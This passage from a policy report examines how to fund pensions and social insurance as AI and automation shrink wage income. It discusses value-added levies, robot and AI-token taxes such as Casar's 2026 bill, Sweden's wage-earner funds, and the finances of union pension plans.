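These are mostly forecasts from models, and no one has tested them on a country that made the full switch. They also depend on how much work disappears. If employment holds up, the levy puts investment at risk to solve a problem that does not yet exist, which is a good reason it has failed so far. Rürup's case becomes much stronger if employment falls sharply.

In the 1980s, some German lawyers also objected that the levy was neither a proper insurance contribution nor a tax that the constitution allowed. The Constitutional Court took a broader view of social insurance in 1987, when it upheld charges on companies that market the work of artists. *Einführung einer Wertschöpfungsabgabe zur Finanzierung der Sozialversicherung* (2025), by the parliament's researchers, concludes that this ruling probably removes the objection.

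German courts protect pension claims as a form of property because insured people earned them with their own contributions, and the employer's share counts as the worker's own. A levy on value added is not paid on behalf of any particular worker, so replacing the employer's share with it would probably weaken that protection and could make it easier for a later government to cut pensions.

### Germany's proposals in 2026

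The German labour ministry told the parliament's researchers that it knew of no important new findings on the levy since 2017. By 2026 the parties were mostly discussing other ways to raise money from income other than wages. The Social Democrats (SPD) want people to pay health and care contributions on rents and investment income too, according to Fiedler's *SPD-Vorstoß zur Gesundheitsabgabe erntet Kritik* (2026). Their plan is closer to the French CSG than to Dallinger's levy. The executives' association ULA objects that it postpones necessary reforms.

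In September 2026 the SPD's members of parliament also planned to endorse higher taxes on productivity gains from AI and on large technology companies, according to eco (2026), the internet industry's association, which opposes these taxes. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister from the conservative CDU, said in an interview published on October 13 that Germany must tax the very high revenue from AI and use the money to retrain workers. But he told broadcasters the same day that he was not talking about new taxes. He gave no rate, base or timetable, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*.

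Experts told Kipper (*Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, 2026) that an AI tax would miss the cause of the crisis in social insurance and hurt medium-sized firms. The Left party took the opposite side in *KI-Steuer* (Fraktion Die Linke im Bundestag) and called for urgent action. The union federation DGB is campaigning for a tax plan that would relieve 95% of employees and charge the richest 5% more. The financial company MLP warned in *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026) that AI could change the funding of social insurance about as much as ageing will, and that the government's pension reform overlooks this.

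### A European budget under automation

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, estimate what automation would do to the budgets of the 27 EU countries, which mostly tax work more heavily than capital and pay for schools and hospitals out of taxes. They write the deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added, as

b = sE − τL·sL − τK·(1 − sL) − τC·(1 − sE) − r

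The deficit is spending on public services, minus taxes on labour, capital and private consumption, minus r. The term r is other taxes minus pensions, other cash benefits and remaining spending.

| Symbol | Meaning | EU value, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| sE | Public services as a share of value added | 18.3% |
| sL | Labour share | 51.9% |
| τL | Tax rate on labour, including social contributions | 37.0% |
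| τK | Tax rate on capital income | 19.6% |
| τC | Tax rate on private consumption | 19.6% |

When €100 of income moves from wages to capital, the state collects €19.60 on it instead of €37. Each one-point fall in the labour share therefore adds 0.174 points to the deficit, unless spending on services falls relative to the economy.

In the benchmark scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. Output rises by 12.3%. Wages rise by only 2.8%, while capital income grows by 23%, so the labour share falls by about 4.5 points. This widens the deficit by 0.79 points of value added. Public services add another 0.09 points because they grow with demand and become slightly more expensive relative to other goods. They become more expensive because they need many workers and wages have risen. With rounding, the deficit rises by 0.87 points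 in total, about two-thirds of the increase in age-related spending that the European Commission expects between 2022 and 2070.

Tax revenue still rises in this scenario, but more slowly than the economy. Automating public services as fast as the private sector makes the deficit slightly worse (0.92 points), because the extra output goes to lightly taxed capital and people want more services as they grow richer.

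The result reverses if governments hold the quantity of public services fixed. Output then grows by 14%, the cost of the same schools and hospitals falls by about two points of value added, and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. Voters might not accept hospitals that treat no more patients while private consumption grows by 17%. Dynan and colleagues similarly doubted that Congress would let American public services fall behind. Public services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but they would grow by 11.3% if they followed demand.

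The benchmark assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with wages, their share of value added would fall by 1.5 points, more than offsetting the higher deficit. A pension fund that is funded by wage contributions and pays wage-linked pensions would stay in balance, since both would rise by 2.8%, but pensions would grow more slowly than the economy.

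This depends on the generous assumptions that nobody becomes unemployed and that firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed price. When Bastani and colleagues hold the amount of capital fixed, which they compare to the short run, wages fall by 9% to 10%. Contributions on wages would fall by the same proportion, and the deficit would rise by 0.47 points.

The gap between the two tax rates explains most of the differences between countries. The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, and by 1.43 in Slovakia, where it is 29 points. Italy has one of the widest gaps despite IRAP, but the measurement counts the income of its many self-employed people as capital income.

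Dallinger's levy would narrow this gap. If EU governments replaced five points of the labour tax with a levy of about 2.6% on all value added, they would raise the same money at first. The gap would shrink from 17.4 to 12.4 points. In the benchmark, the revenue lost through the falling labour share would drop from 0.79 to about 0.56 points. The model cannot test the old objection that such a levy would discourage investment, because its taxes fall on households and do not affect what firms pay for capital.

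Foreign ownership changes the results more than any other assumption here. Suppose Europeans keep the capital they have and foreign investors finance all the new machines and software, as might happen if companies outside the EU own the AI systems. About a fifth of capital income then goes abroad, where European consumption taxes do not reach it. If countries tax only their own residents' capital income, they also lose the tax on this income, and the deficit rises by 2.9 points.

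The deficit now rises by the same amount whether public services follow demand or stay fixed, because Europeans' own income grows only through wages and they would demand hardly any more services. If countries instead tax capital income where firms use the capital, the deficit rises by 0.8 points when services follow demand and by 0.2 points when they stay fixed. Wildberger asked for something similar in his interview when he said that companies must pay tax in Germany on the growth they create there. For the EU as a whole, such a rule is worth two to three points of value added in the model, provided that it does not drive investors away.

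## Robot taxes and token taxes: what they would raise and for whom

An automation tax applies only to machines or software, unlike the value-added levies that Germany and Austria debated. Of the proposals in the table, only South Korea's took effect, and it cut a subsidy instead of creating a new tax.

| Proposal | What it charges | Rate | Revenue | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament committee, 2017 | A robot's work, or its use and upkeep | None given | No estimate | Displaced workers, through support and retraining |
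| South Korea, 2017 | Investment in automation equipment, through a smaller tax credit | Up to 2% of the investment | Up to 20 billion won per trillion invested | The treasury |
| Bill Gates, 2017 | A robot that does a worker's job | "Similar" to the tax on the worker | $7,650 a year per $50,000 job, counting payroll taxes only | Public services such as care and schools |
| Bill Gates, 2026 | AI tokens and robots | Payroll-tax rates, in one version | The same, at those rates | Retraining and the safety net |
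| Greg Casar's bill, 2026 | The value of tokens, or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | $3 billion a year on sales of $100 billion | A federal job-creation programme |

The dollar amounts are calculations explained below, not official forecasts.

### The European Parliament, 2017

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, suggested in a draft report that companies might have to disclose how much robots and AI contributed to their results. The purpose was "taxation and social security contributions", according to Social Europe's *Taxing The Robots?* (2017).

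By January 2017 the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had settled on vaguer wording. In its *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), it worried that robots could weaken social security and pension contributions if the tax base stayed the same. It wanted the EU to examine a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs.

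Parliament adopted the rest of the report on February 16, 2017, by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions (EU Reporter, *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, 2017). The adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017), does not contain the robot-tax passage. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that Delvaux blamed a coalition of liberals and conservatives for refusing to consider the effect on jobs, while the robotics industry welcomed the decision.

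A European Parliament committee raised a robot tax and a basic income in separate passages and asked only for study and debate. According to il manifesto's *European Parliament*, members voted 328 to 286 against a basic income financed by a robot tax, but that description makes the plan sound more definite than it was. Even a yes vote would not have created a tax, because the European Commission may decline Parliament's recommendations if it gives reasons.

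### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korean firms that bought automation equipment could deduct between 3% and 7% of its cost from their corporate tax. The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported that the government proposed to extend it for two years at rates up to two percentage points lower. According to The Korea Times' *Don’t tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3% to 1% for large firms and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized firms, but stayed at 7% for small firms. A large firm that spent 1 billion won on a production line could then deduct 10 million won instead of 30 million, and the treasury kept the other 20 million as ordinary corporate tax.

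Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, used Korea's 2018 cut in the tax credit as a natural experiment. A later version, in the dissertation *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), found that Korean industries installed 28% fewer robots after the cut, relative to the same industries in Japan. Firms that lost part of the credit reduced their yearly investment in fixed assets by about 3% of total assets compared with unaffected firms.

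The fall in robot installations is surprisingly large. Losing two points of credit raises the after-tax price of a robot by about 2%, so each 1% increase in price would have reduced installations by about 14%. Korean and Japanese industry probably differed in other ways in those years, and the estimated effect of the credit would include the effects of those differences.

The effect on jobs is less certain. In the 2025 version, Holtmann and colleagues reported that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and employment rose only in firms with easy access to finance. Those firms also invested more productively afterwards, which suggests that the credit encouraged them to buy too many robots. Firms short of money cut investment without hiring more. The reform therefore did much more to reduce robot purchases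 than to enlarge the wage base that pays for social insurance.

### Bill Gates's proposals

Delaney (2017) asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates whether governments should tax factory robots. Gates replied that a worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and Social Security tax, and that "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He wanted governments to spend the money on care for the elderly, smaller school classes and help for children with special needs. He wanted governments to direct the spending because he did not think businesses would use the money to reduce inequality.

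Gates returned to the idea in an essay in August 2026, adding AI tokens, the units of text or data that a model processes. According to Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026), he argued that an employer pays payroll tax on a worker but can usually deduct the cost of a robot at once. TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* notes that the essay does not set out a detailed tax.

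The second half of Gates's comparison is misleading because firms also deduct wages immediately, so an immediate write-off for robots treats robots and workers alike under the tax on profits. The difference is the payroll tax, which Gates focused on in a later interview. He suggested defining a unit of labour and charging the same payroll tax whether a human or a robot supplies it, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). FICA is the law behind the Social Security and Medicare payroll taxes, which total 15.3% of most workers' wages.

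Social Security and Medicare taxes on a $50,000 wage come to $7,650 a year, half of it paid by the employer. The worker costs the employer $53,825 and takes home $46,175 before income tax. Without a robot tax, the firm replaces the worker with any machine that costs less than $53,825 a year. If the machine also owed $7,650, the firm would replace the worker only if the machine cost less than $46,175 before that tax. This is the same amount the worker receives, so payroll taxes would no longer affect the choice.

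This tax would save few jobs where machines are much cheaper than people. A $100,000 robot that lasts ten years costs $10,000 a year, or $17,650 with the tax, about a third of what the worker costs. The firm would still buy the robot, but if Congress gave the tax revenue to Social Security and Medicare, it would replace the $6,200 and $1,450 a year that they would otherwise lose. This is the only one of the five proposals modelled on a tax that already pays for social insurance.

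### Greg Casar's token tax

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, a former labour organiser who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the first detailed token tax bill in this group on August 6, 2026. The House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to two committees. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

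Companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them would pay the higher of two amounts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives these as 2% of the value of tokens and 3% of revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliated companies. The rates would rise if unemployment exceeded 5%. The unemployment measure would also count people who have given up looking for work, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt.

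If a company sells all its tokens at the market price, 3% of its revenue exceeds 2% of its token value. The token calculation matters only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the company's revenue, for example because it gives away a chatbot. Casar told the New York Times's DealBook, in an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that the double test stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

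All the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would award grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure, and up to a fifth of the money could pay for training. Employers would have to offer health cover comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

Other members of Congress have proposed different tax bases. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Senator Ron Wyden wants to tax the receipts of data centre operators. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that they would use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The money could pay for public lands, affordable housing and the clean-up of hazardous waste, so little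 of it would replace lost wages or contributions. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would help workers through a temporary fund financed from AI infrastructure, without taxing the use of AI.

### A token tax in dollars

Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) gives no revenue estimate, but an example shows the scale. Suppose AI companies sell 50 quadrillion tokens a year (50 million billion) at an average price of $2 per million:

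50,000,000,000 million tokens × $2 = $100 billion

The 3% rate then raises $3 billion. Social Security's retirement fund received $1,249 billion in 2025, or about $3.4 billion a day, so a year of the token tax would equal less than one day of the fund's income. The fund spent $200 billion more than it received that year, and covering that gap would require a tax of 200% of the price. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay 10%. That rate would raise $10 billion on the same sales.

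The tax raises little because employers spend much less on tokens than on the wages they replace. If software that uses $5,000 worth of tokens a year replaces a worker earning $50,000, Social Security loses $6,200 and the 3% tax brings in $150. The rate would have to be 124% to make up the loss. The gap widens as software improves and its price falls.

Falling prices are a further problem for Casar's tax because it is a percentage of value. If the price per token halves, companies must sell twice as many tokens for the tax to raise the same amount. A fixed charge per million tokens would bring in steadier revenue because, like the miners' royalty on coal, it would not depend on the price. It would also rise relative to the price each time AI got cheaper.

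Casar intends the tax to start small and grow with unemployment. At $80,000 a job, including health cover and overheads, $3 billion would pay for 37,500 jobs. One percentage point of US unemployment is about 1.7 million people. If AI sales reached $1 trillion and the rate rose to 10%, the tax would raise $100 billion and pay for 1.25 million jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defends the bill on similar grounds, saying the tax will raise little money if forecasts of mass job losses prove wrong.

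### Economists' arguments for and against taxing machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took more than 25% of the return to labour in the 2010s, but only about 10% of the return to equipment and software, which fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Firms therefore automate some tasks that people could do almost as cheaply. Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points.

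A rise of 0.78 percentage points in the labour share would bring Social Security about $19 billion a year at 2026 levels, roughly six times the revenue in the token tax example. But the proposed reform would achieve this rise partly by cutting taxes on labour, which include the payroll tax. Social Security could lose more from a lower rate than it gained from a larger base. The proposal recommends a special tax on automation only if Congress cannot rebalance the main taxes.

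Their result assumes that employment starts out too low, because wages and hiring do not fully adjust, and that savers do not respond to taxes much more strongly than workers do. If capital could easily leave the country, the best tax rate on it would be lower and much of the argument would fail.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) justifies a temporary robot tax on grounds of fairness. In the paper's model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make non-routine workers more productive. The government would like to compensate routine workers directly but can't, because it observes people's incomes and not their skills. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes redistribution through the income tax easier.

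The model assumes that older routine workers cannot change occupation, while young people can still choose their training. The best tax therefore falls to zero once the older workers have retired. If AI kept making new skills obsolete, each generation could include people who had trained for the wrong job, and the tax would be justified for longer. But a tax that protected highly paid lawyers or analysts from AI would widen the pay gap, so fairness would be a reason to oppose it.

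Korinek and Lockwood, who warn about the decline of labour income, would rather tax consumption and economic rents. An economic rent is income beyond what is needed to bring a resource into use, such as income from well-placed land or a monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood follow an old principle in public finance that a government should tax what people consume and leave firms free to produce it by the cheapest method.

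Suppose a machine can do a job for $40 and a worker would cost $45. If the government puts a $6 tax on the machine, the firm hires the worker, the government collects nothing and the job costs $5 more than necessary. A $6 tax on the finished product raises money whether the firm uses the machine or the worker, as long as people still buy the product. By the same reasoning, a tax on tokens that households buy for entertainment is an ordinary consumption tax, but a tax on tokens that a hospital uses to read scans makes health care more expensive.

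Consumption is also a far larger tax base. Household spending is about two thirds of American GDP, so a 1% tax on all of it would raise roughly $210 billion a year, enough to cover the retirement fund's 2025 shortfall. Exempting food or rent would reduce the revenue. Retirees would also pay the tax, and so cover part of the cost of their own pensions.

This argument depends on whether the government can tax consumption and rents and is willing to use the proceeds for people who lose their jobs. If it does neither, production is efficient but displaced workers get nothing. Korinek and Lockwood also expect their preferred tax base to fail eventually if autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of output, leaving less for people to consume. At that stage, they consider taxing the AI systems directly.

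*The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that each firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales. Suppose ten firms serve a town, and each worker spends $40,000 a year with them. One firm replaces a worker with software and saves $20,000. It loses a tenth of the worker's spending, or $4,000, so the layoff is profitable. The other nine firms together lose $36,000. If all ten firms do the same, each saves $20,000 and loses $40,000 in sales.

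No firm can prevent this by holding back, because its competitors would still automate. In the example, a tax slightly above $16,000 per replaced job would remove the gain from a layoff. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a basic income and taxes on profits would not solve the problem, because neither changes what a firm gains from one more layoff.

Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion holds only if the lost spending does not come back. If the worker soon finds another job at the same pay, or if the owners spend their gains in the same town, the other firms lose little or nothing. The Korea Times' commentary calls the claim that lost jobs shrink demand "as simple as it is wrong", because higher productivity creates new demand. American figures for early 2026, when hours worked were still rising, do not show the collapse in spending that Falk and Tsoukalas describe. Their argument is a reason to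 prepare a tax that would take effect if displaced workers stopped finding new jobs, much as the rates in Casar's bill rise with unemployment.

### Objections and replies

Critics ask how a tax office would recognise a robot. It is hard to say whether a machine replaces workers or helps them, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, and most machines do some of both. The European Parliament's list of features of a "smart robot" included a physical body, so it would have excluded office software. The Swiss tax scholar Xavier Oberson suggested avoiding the need to define a robot by taxing an imputed salary, an estimate of what the replaced workers would have earned. Switzerland already taxes homeowners in a similar way on the rent they save. The tax office can estimate the imputed salary in the year of the layoff, but it would have to guess when a new firm opens with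 no staff to replace.

Tokens are easier to count because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers, as Casar pointed out in The American Prospect. Open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, are harder to tax. Under the bill, a company that runs one owes the tax only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The tax office would have to establish the company's purpose, as the actors' union must when an advertiser uses a synthetic performer. A company could say that it wanted faster service and that the smaller staff was incidental.

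South Korea did not have to define which equipment to cover because its tax law already specified what qualified for the credit. Governments can cut an existing subsidy without a new definition, but the most they can gain is the full amount of the subsidy.

A tax might also push production abroad. The Tax Foundation argues that ending immediate write-offs for American data centres, as Wyden and Senator Mark Warner propose, could lead companies to build them in other countries. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also warns that blocking data centres would send them overseas. But he wants to abolish the present subsidies, and predicts that companies would still build data centres in the United States without them because demand is strong.

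The objection is stronger against a tax on equipment or electricity than against a tax on sales. A company can avoid Salinas's charge by moving its servers to Canada, but the move would not avoid a tax on sales to American customers, provided the law covered foreign sellers and the tax authorities could collect from them. An American manufacturer that uses taxed AI would still have higher costs than a foreign competitor that does not, unless the government also put a charge on imports.

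The oldest objection is that a robot tax slows growth. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called Gates's 2017 proposal "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University argued that fewer robots would mean lower growth and, where robots help workers, less hiring. Gates replied in 2026 that his critics ignore the value of work to people and society, and that a richer economy can afford "a little inefficiency". According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told interviewers he was open to higher taxes on the very rich but disagreed with taxing robots and tokens.

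South Korea's experience gives some support to both sides. After South Korea reduced its tax credit, firms with easy access to finance invested more productively, while firms without it invested less. But the country was reducing a subsidy, which can correct a distortion, whereas a new tax would create one. The evidence for ending special tax breaks for machines is therefore stronger than the evidence for taxing them more heavily than other equipment.

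Gates's two aims also conflict, because a tax that stops firms from replacing workers collects little money. Social Security can still benefit, since it keeps the payroll tax on those jobs. A low tax, such as Casar's initial 3%, would raise some money but prevent few layoffs.

Casar's critics ask why he does not tax corporate profits instead, which would let companies use as much AI as they liked before paying. He answers that the use of AI would grow along with unemployment, while profits may have nothing to do with AI. It is reasonable to want revenue that rises with unemployment, but the increase would be too small if each lost job brings in only $150. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect an AI tax to do far less than its supporters hope and recommend reforming capital taxation as a whole.

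### Who would control the money

None of these proposals would automatically pay a union or a joint benefit fund. South Korea's extra revenue went to the treasury. The European Parliament's committee had public support and retraining in mind, and in 2017 Gates wanted the government to decide how to use the money. Payroll taxes on robots could strengthen Social Security, but government officials run its trust funds.

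Casar's bill comes closest to giving unions a share of the revenue, because his office lists them among the organisations that could receive grants. A union would have to compete for the money and spend it on job creation or training, so it could not use it to replace lost dues. It would gain members only if the new workers joined. If a third of the 37,500 workers in the example joined, roughly the public-sector rate, and paid the average dues of 2021, unions would receive about $13 million a year. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees both support the bill, and some of the jobs would be in fields where the two unions already have members.

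Social Security would benefit in the same indirect way. If the 37,500 jobs paid $55,000 each, the payroll tax on them would come to about $256 million a year.

Congress could send the revenue straight to workers' funds. Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act restricts payments by employers, not those by the government, and the rescues of 2019 and 2021 put public money into multiemployer pension plans. But the revenue would be small compared with what such plans need. At the early 2025 rate, Central States pays out about $3.3 billion a year more than it collects in contributions, so the entire $3 billion from the token tax example would not quite cover that one fund's gap.

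## Shares in place of contributions: Sweden's wage-earner funds and union pension capital

The government collects the revenue from a tax on machines and decides who benefits. Workers' institutions could instead own part of the companies that profit from the machines, and fund themselves from dividends and share gains as wages shrink. In the 1970s, Swedish unions drew up the most ambitious plan for this. American pension funds now own shares on a far larger scale, but their trustees have less freedom in how they use them.

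### Meidner's plan

LO, the confederation of Sweden's manual workers' unions, bargained nationally so that people doing similar work earned similar pay, whatever their employer could afford. If the national rate was 40 kronor an hour and a successful firm could have paid 50, the firm's owners kept the other 10, and low-paid workers elsewhere gained nothing from the restraint. LO asked its economist Rudolf Meidner for a remedy. *Employee Investment Funds* (Meidner 1978) lists three aims: to support the common wage policy, to check the concentration of wealth and to give employees more influence over the economy. The plan's mechanism suits an economy in which profits grow faster than wages, though automation was not among its aims.

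LO's congress adopted the plan in 1976. Each year, firms above a certain size would issue new voting shares worth 20% of their pre-tax profits to union-controlled funds. Meidner suggested a threshold of between 50 and 100 employees. The money would stay in the firm, but the existing owners would hold a smaller part of it. The funds could never sell the shares, and no worker could own any individually. According to *Contradictions of Social Democracy* (Ikebe, 2022), Meidner and his colleague Anna Hedborg rejected individual shares in 1974 while their train stood at Heidelberg station, after seeing an advertisement in which a banker handed a beaming worker a share certificate.

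Take a firm with 1,000 shares and 100 million kronor of capital that earns 10% a year. It owes the fund shares worth 2 million kronor, so it issues 20 new ones, and the fund then owns 20 shares out of 1,020, or just under 2%. If the firm earns the same rate p every year, the fund's part after t years is

1 − 1/(1 + 0.2p)^t

del Rosal (2025), in *Los fondos de inversión de los asalariados en Suecia*, derives this formula. It gives the following results.

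| Profit as a share of capital | Fund owns after 10 years | After 25 years | First year with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 22% | 70 |
| 10% | 18% | 39% | 36 |
| 15% | 26% | 52% | 24 |
| 20% | 32% | 62% | 18 |

The figures in LO's own table were slightly more cautious. OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's $8 Trillion Question* reports projections that workers at Volvo would have working control in five years and a majority within twenty.

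If a firm doubled its profit rate from 10% to 20% by replacing staff with machines, the unions would get their majority in half the time. But the income would arrive slowly, unlike the miners' royalty, which brought in its full amount from the first ton. The funds could not sell shares, so they could spend only dividends. If the firm in the example paid out 4 million kronor a year, the fund would receive about 80,000 in the first year and 720,000 after ten years.

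Meidner wanted unions to spend much of the dividend money on workers' education, research and culture. That money would have given them an income that did not depend on dues. An American employer that gave shares to a union would probably break Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act.

Some of the strongest objections came from other trade unionists. West German unions had debated similar plans, and their largest, the metalworkers' IG Metall, opposed them all. It argued in 1972 that profit-sharing would leave less room for wage demands. Its researcher Karl Pitz added that spreading ownership more widely would not give workers control over production. Meidner's insistence on voting shares met Pitz's objection but not the one about wages. A union that owns half a company gains as a shareholder when the company holds down pay or replaces union members with machines.

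Multinational companies posed a practical difficulty because the plan covered only profits made in Sweden, and a company could report low profits there by overcharging its Swedish branch for supplies. Meidner and Hedborg suggested estimating the Swedish profit from that of the whole group. Today the same difficulty would arise in any country whose firms buy AI from abroad, because much of the profit would go to a company whose shares the funds could not claim.

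### The weaker law of 1983

The leaders of the Social Democratic Party, LO's political ally, never accepted the plan. The party lost the 1976 election after 44 years in government. In 1978 a joint committee of the party and LO raised the size threshold to 500 employees and added the aim of raising more investment capital for industry, but the party's leaders rejected that version too.

In 1981 Kjell-Olof Feldt, soon to be finance minister, produced a plan in which companies would give the funds cash to buy shares rather than issue new shares to them. Companies would pay 20% of profits above a normal level instead of 20% of all profits, which reduced the amount by as much as two thirds. The funds would also need willing sellers. Only about 130 of Sweden's roughly 100,000 joint-stock companies were listed on the stock exchange, and only 3% to 6% of listed shares changed hands each year.

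Employers fought this version much harder than the original. Their confederation planned to spend 1.4 million kronor against the funds in 1978. In 1982 business groups spent about 60 million, more than all the parties combined spent on that year's election. On October 4, 1983, about 75,000 people marched through Stockholm against the funds, though del Rosal cites estimates of up to 100,000. Opponents of union-run funds outnumbered supporters by 13 percentage points in 1979 and by 39 points in 1982.

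Many accounts credit this campaign with defeating Meidner's plan. Ikebe disagrees, because the party had already removed the compulsory share issues before most of the campaign took place. The dates support her argument about the original plan. But Feldt weakened the law again in May 1983, when the campaign was well under way, by adding a time limit and a cap on ownership, and the employers may have been partly responsible for those changes.

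Parliament passed the law in December 1983 by 164 votes to 158. During the debate a photographer caught Feldt writing a poem that called his own funds "shit". He later said he had meant it ironically.

### What the funds earned

Sweden set up five regional funds, each with a nine-member board that included five members from the unions. According to del Rosal, the money came from a 20% tax on profits above a threshold and a 0.2% charge on wages, and wage earners bore up to two thirds of the cost. The funds therefore still depended heavily on the contribution base they might have replaced.

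Each fund received about 400 million kronor a year, adjusted for inflation, for seven years. No fund could own more than 8% of a company. Each fund had to pay 3% of its assets to the public pension system every year, which pushed its managers to look for high returns.

The funds did well as investments, earning an average of 15% a year between 1984 and 1991 with help from a booming stock market. By 1990 they had about 15 billion kronor, roughly 3% of the value of the Stockholm exchange. At that size, their yearly payment to the pension system was a useful but small sum of about 450 million kronor.

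The wage-earner funds had little influence over companies, and LO's former president Gunnar Nilsson called them "a little joke in the margin". A fund typically held 1% to 3% of the votes in a listed firm. Even with a public pension fund's votes added, the five funds together held more than 8% in only 20 firms, and another owner had more in every one. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992) conclude in *Swedish wage-earner funds* that the funds broadly met their financial goals but were too small, and received money for too short a time, to give workers much say.

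A conservative-led government took office after the 1991 election and dissolved the funds the next year. It eventually put 6.5 billion kronor into a new public pension fund and about 14 billion into foundations for scientific research. The rules kept the funds collective by giving no individual worker a claim on the assets. This also made the funds easy to abolish, because nobody could sue for a share.

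Quebec's union-sponsored funds have lasted longer. The province's largest union federation, the FTQ, founded one in 1983 with tax breaks for savers and hardly any opposition from business. The fund held $15.6 billion in 2020. Workers invest their savings voluntarily, so this model builds capital from wages and gives nothing to people without wages to save.

### Union pension money in AI companies

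American union pension funds invest hundreds of billions of dollars and public employees' plans invest trillions, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, in the Washington Examiner (2026). The plans that cover members of the Service Employees International Union hold more than $1 trillion, according to Institutional Investor. That is about 28 times the unions' own net assets.

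These plans own stakes in AI companies through stock index funds and private investment funds. A plan that buys a fund tracking the whole American stock market automatically owns shares in the large listed technology companies. If a $10 billion plan put half its money into such a fund, and companies that make AI models and chips accounted for a fifth of the market, it would hold $1 billion of their shares. Many plans have also invested in private equity and venture capital funds, which back younger AI companies and may hold the money for years.

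Angelo Calvello, a consultant and a trustee of a police pension fund, objects to the second kind of investment. In a 2026 column for Institutional Investor, he asked the investment chief of a union plan whether the plan had decided to stay out of funds that back worker-replacing AI. His examples included Artisan, whose slogan is "Stop Hiring Humans", and Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. The chief eventually answered, "We're slitting our workers' throats with their own capital." Calvello accepts that plans can hardly leave the funds they are already in, so he asks them to reconsider new commitments.

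His argument is financial as well as moral. Members who lose their jobs stop contributing, so a plan that finances their replacement reduces its own income. The argument is stronger for venture capital than for listed shares, because a start-up receives the money it raises, whereas a plan that buys Microsoft shares on the exchange pays another investor. Even a start-up can usually find other backers. If a plan refuses to invest and the technology arrives anyway, its members lose their jobs and the plan also misses the profits.

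### When contributions halve

The profits would have to be large to make up for the lost contributions. Suppose a plan has $10 billion, pays $900 million a year in benefits and collects $400 million in contributions. At a 6% return it earns $600 million, so its assets grow by $100 million a year:

$600 million + $400 million − $900 million = $100 million

If automation halves the contributions to $200 million, the plan needs $800 million from its investments to grow by the same amount, an 8% return. If layoffs also push members into early retirement and benefits rise to $1 billion, it needs 9%.

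If the return stays at 6% and benefits at $900 million, the plan shrinks by $100 million in the first year and by more each year after that, until it runs out of money in the 34th year. To replace the missing $200 million at 6%, it would need another $3.3 billion in assets. To pay all benefits from investment income, it would need $15 billion in assets instead of $10 billion. Workers' institutions can rely on investment income only if they build up a great deal of capital before the contributions disappear.

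If the plan owns $1 billion of AI shares, they would have to return 20 percentage points a year more than its other investments to fill the gap of $200 million a year. Some shares have done that for a few years, but trustees cannot count on it for decades. Central States, the truck drivers' fund, holds only bonds, so it would gain nothing from a rise in share prices.

A fall in asset prices does more damage to a plan once its contributions have halved. If the plan's assets drop by 20% to $8 billion, it needs a return of 8.75% to stop shrinking, compared with 6.25% with full contributions. If an AI boom ended in a crash, a plan could therefore lose contributions as its members lost their jobs, and then lose the investment gains that were meant to replace those contributions.

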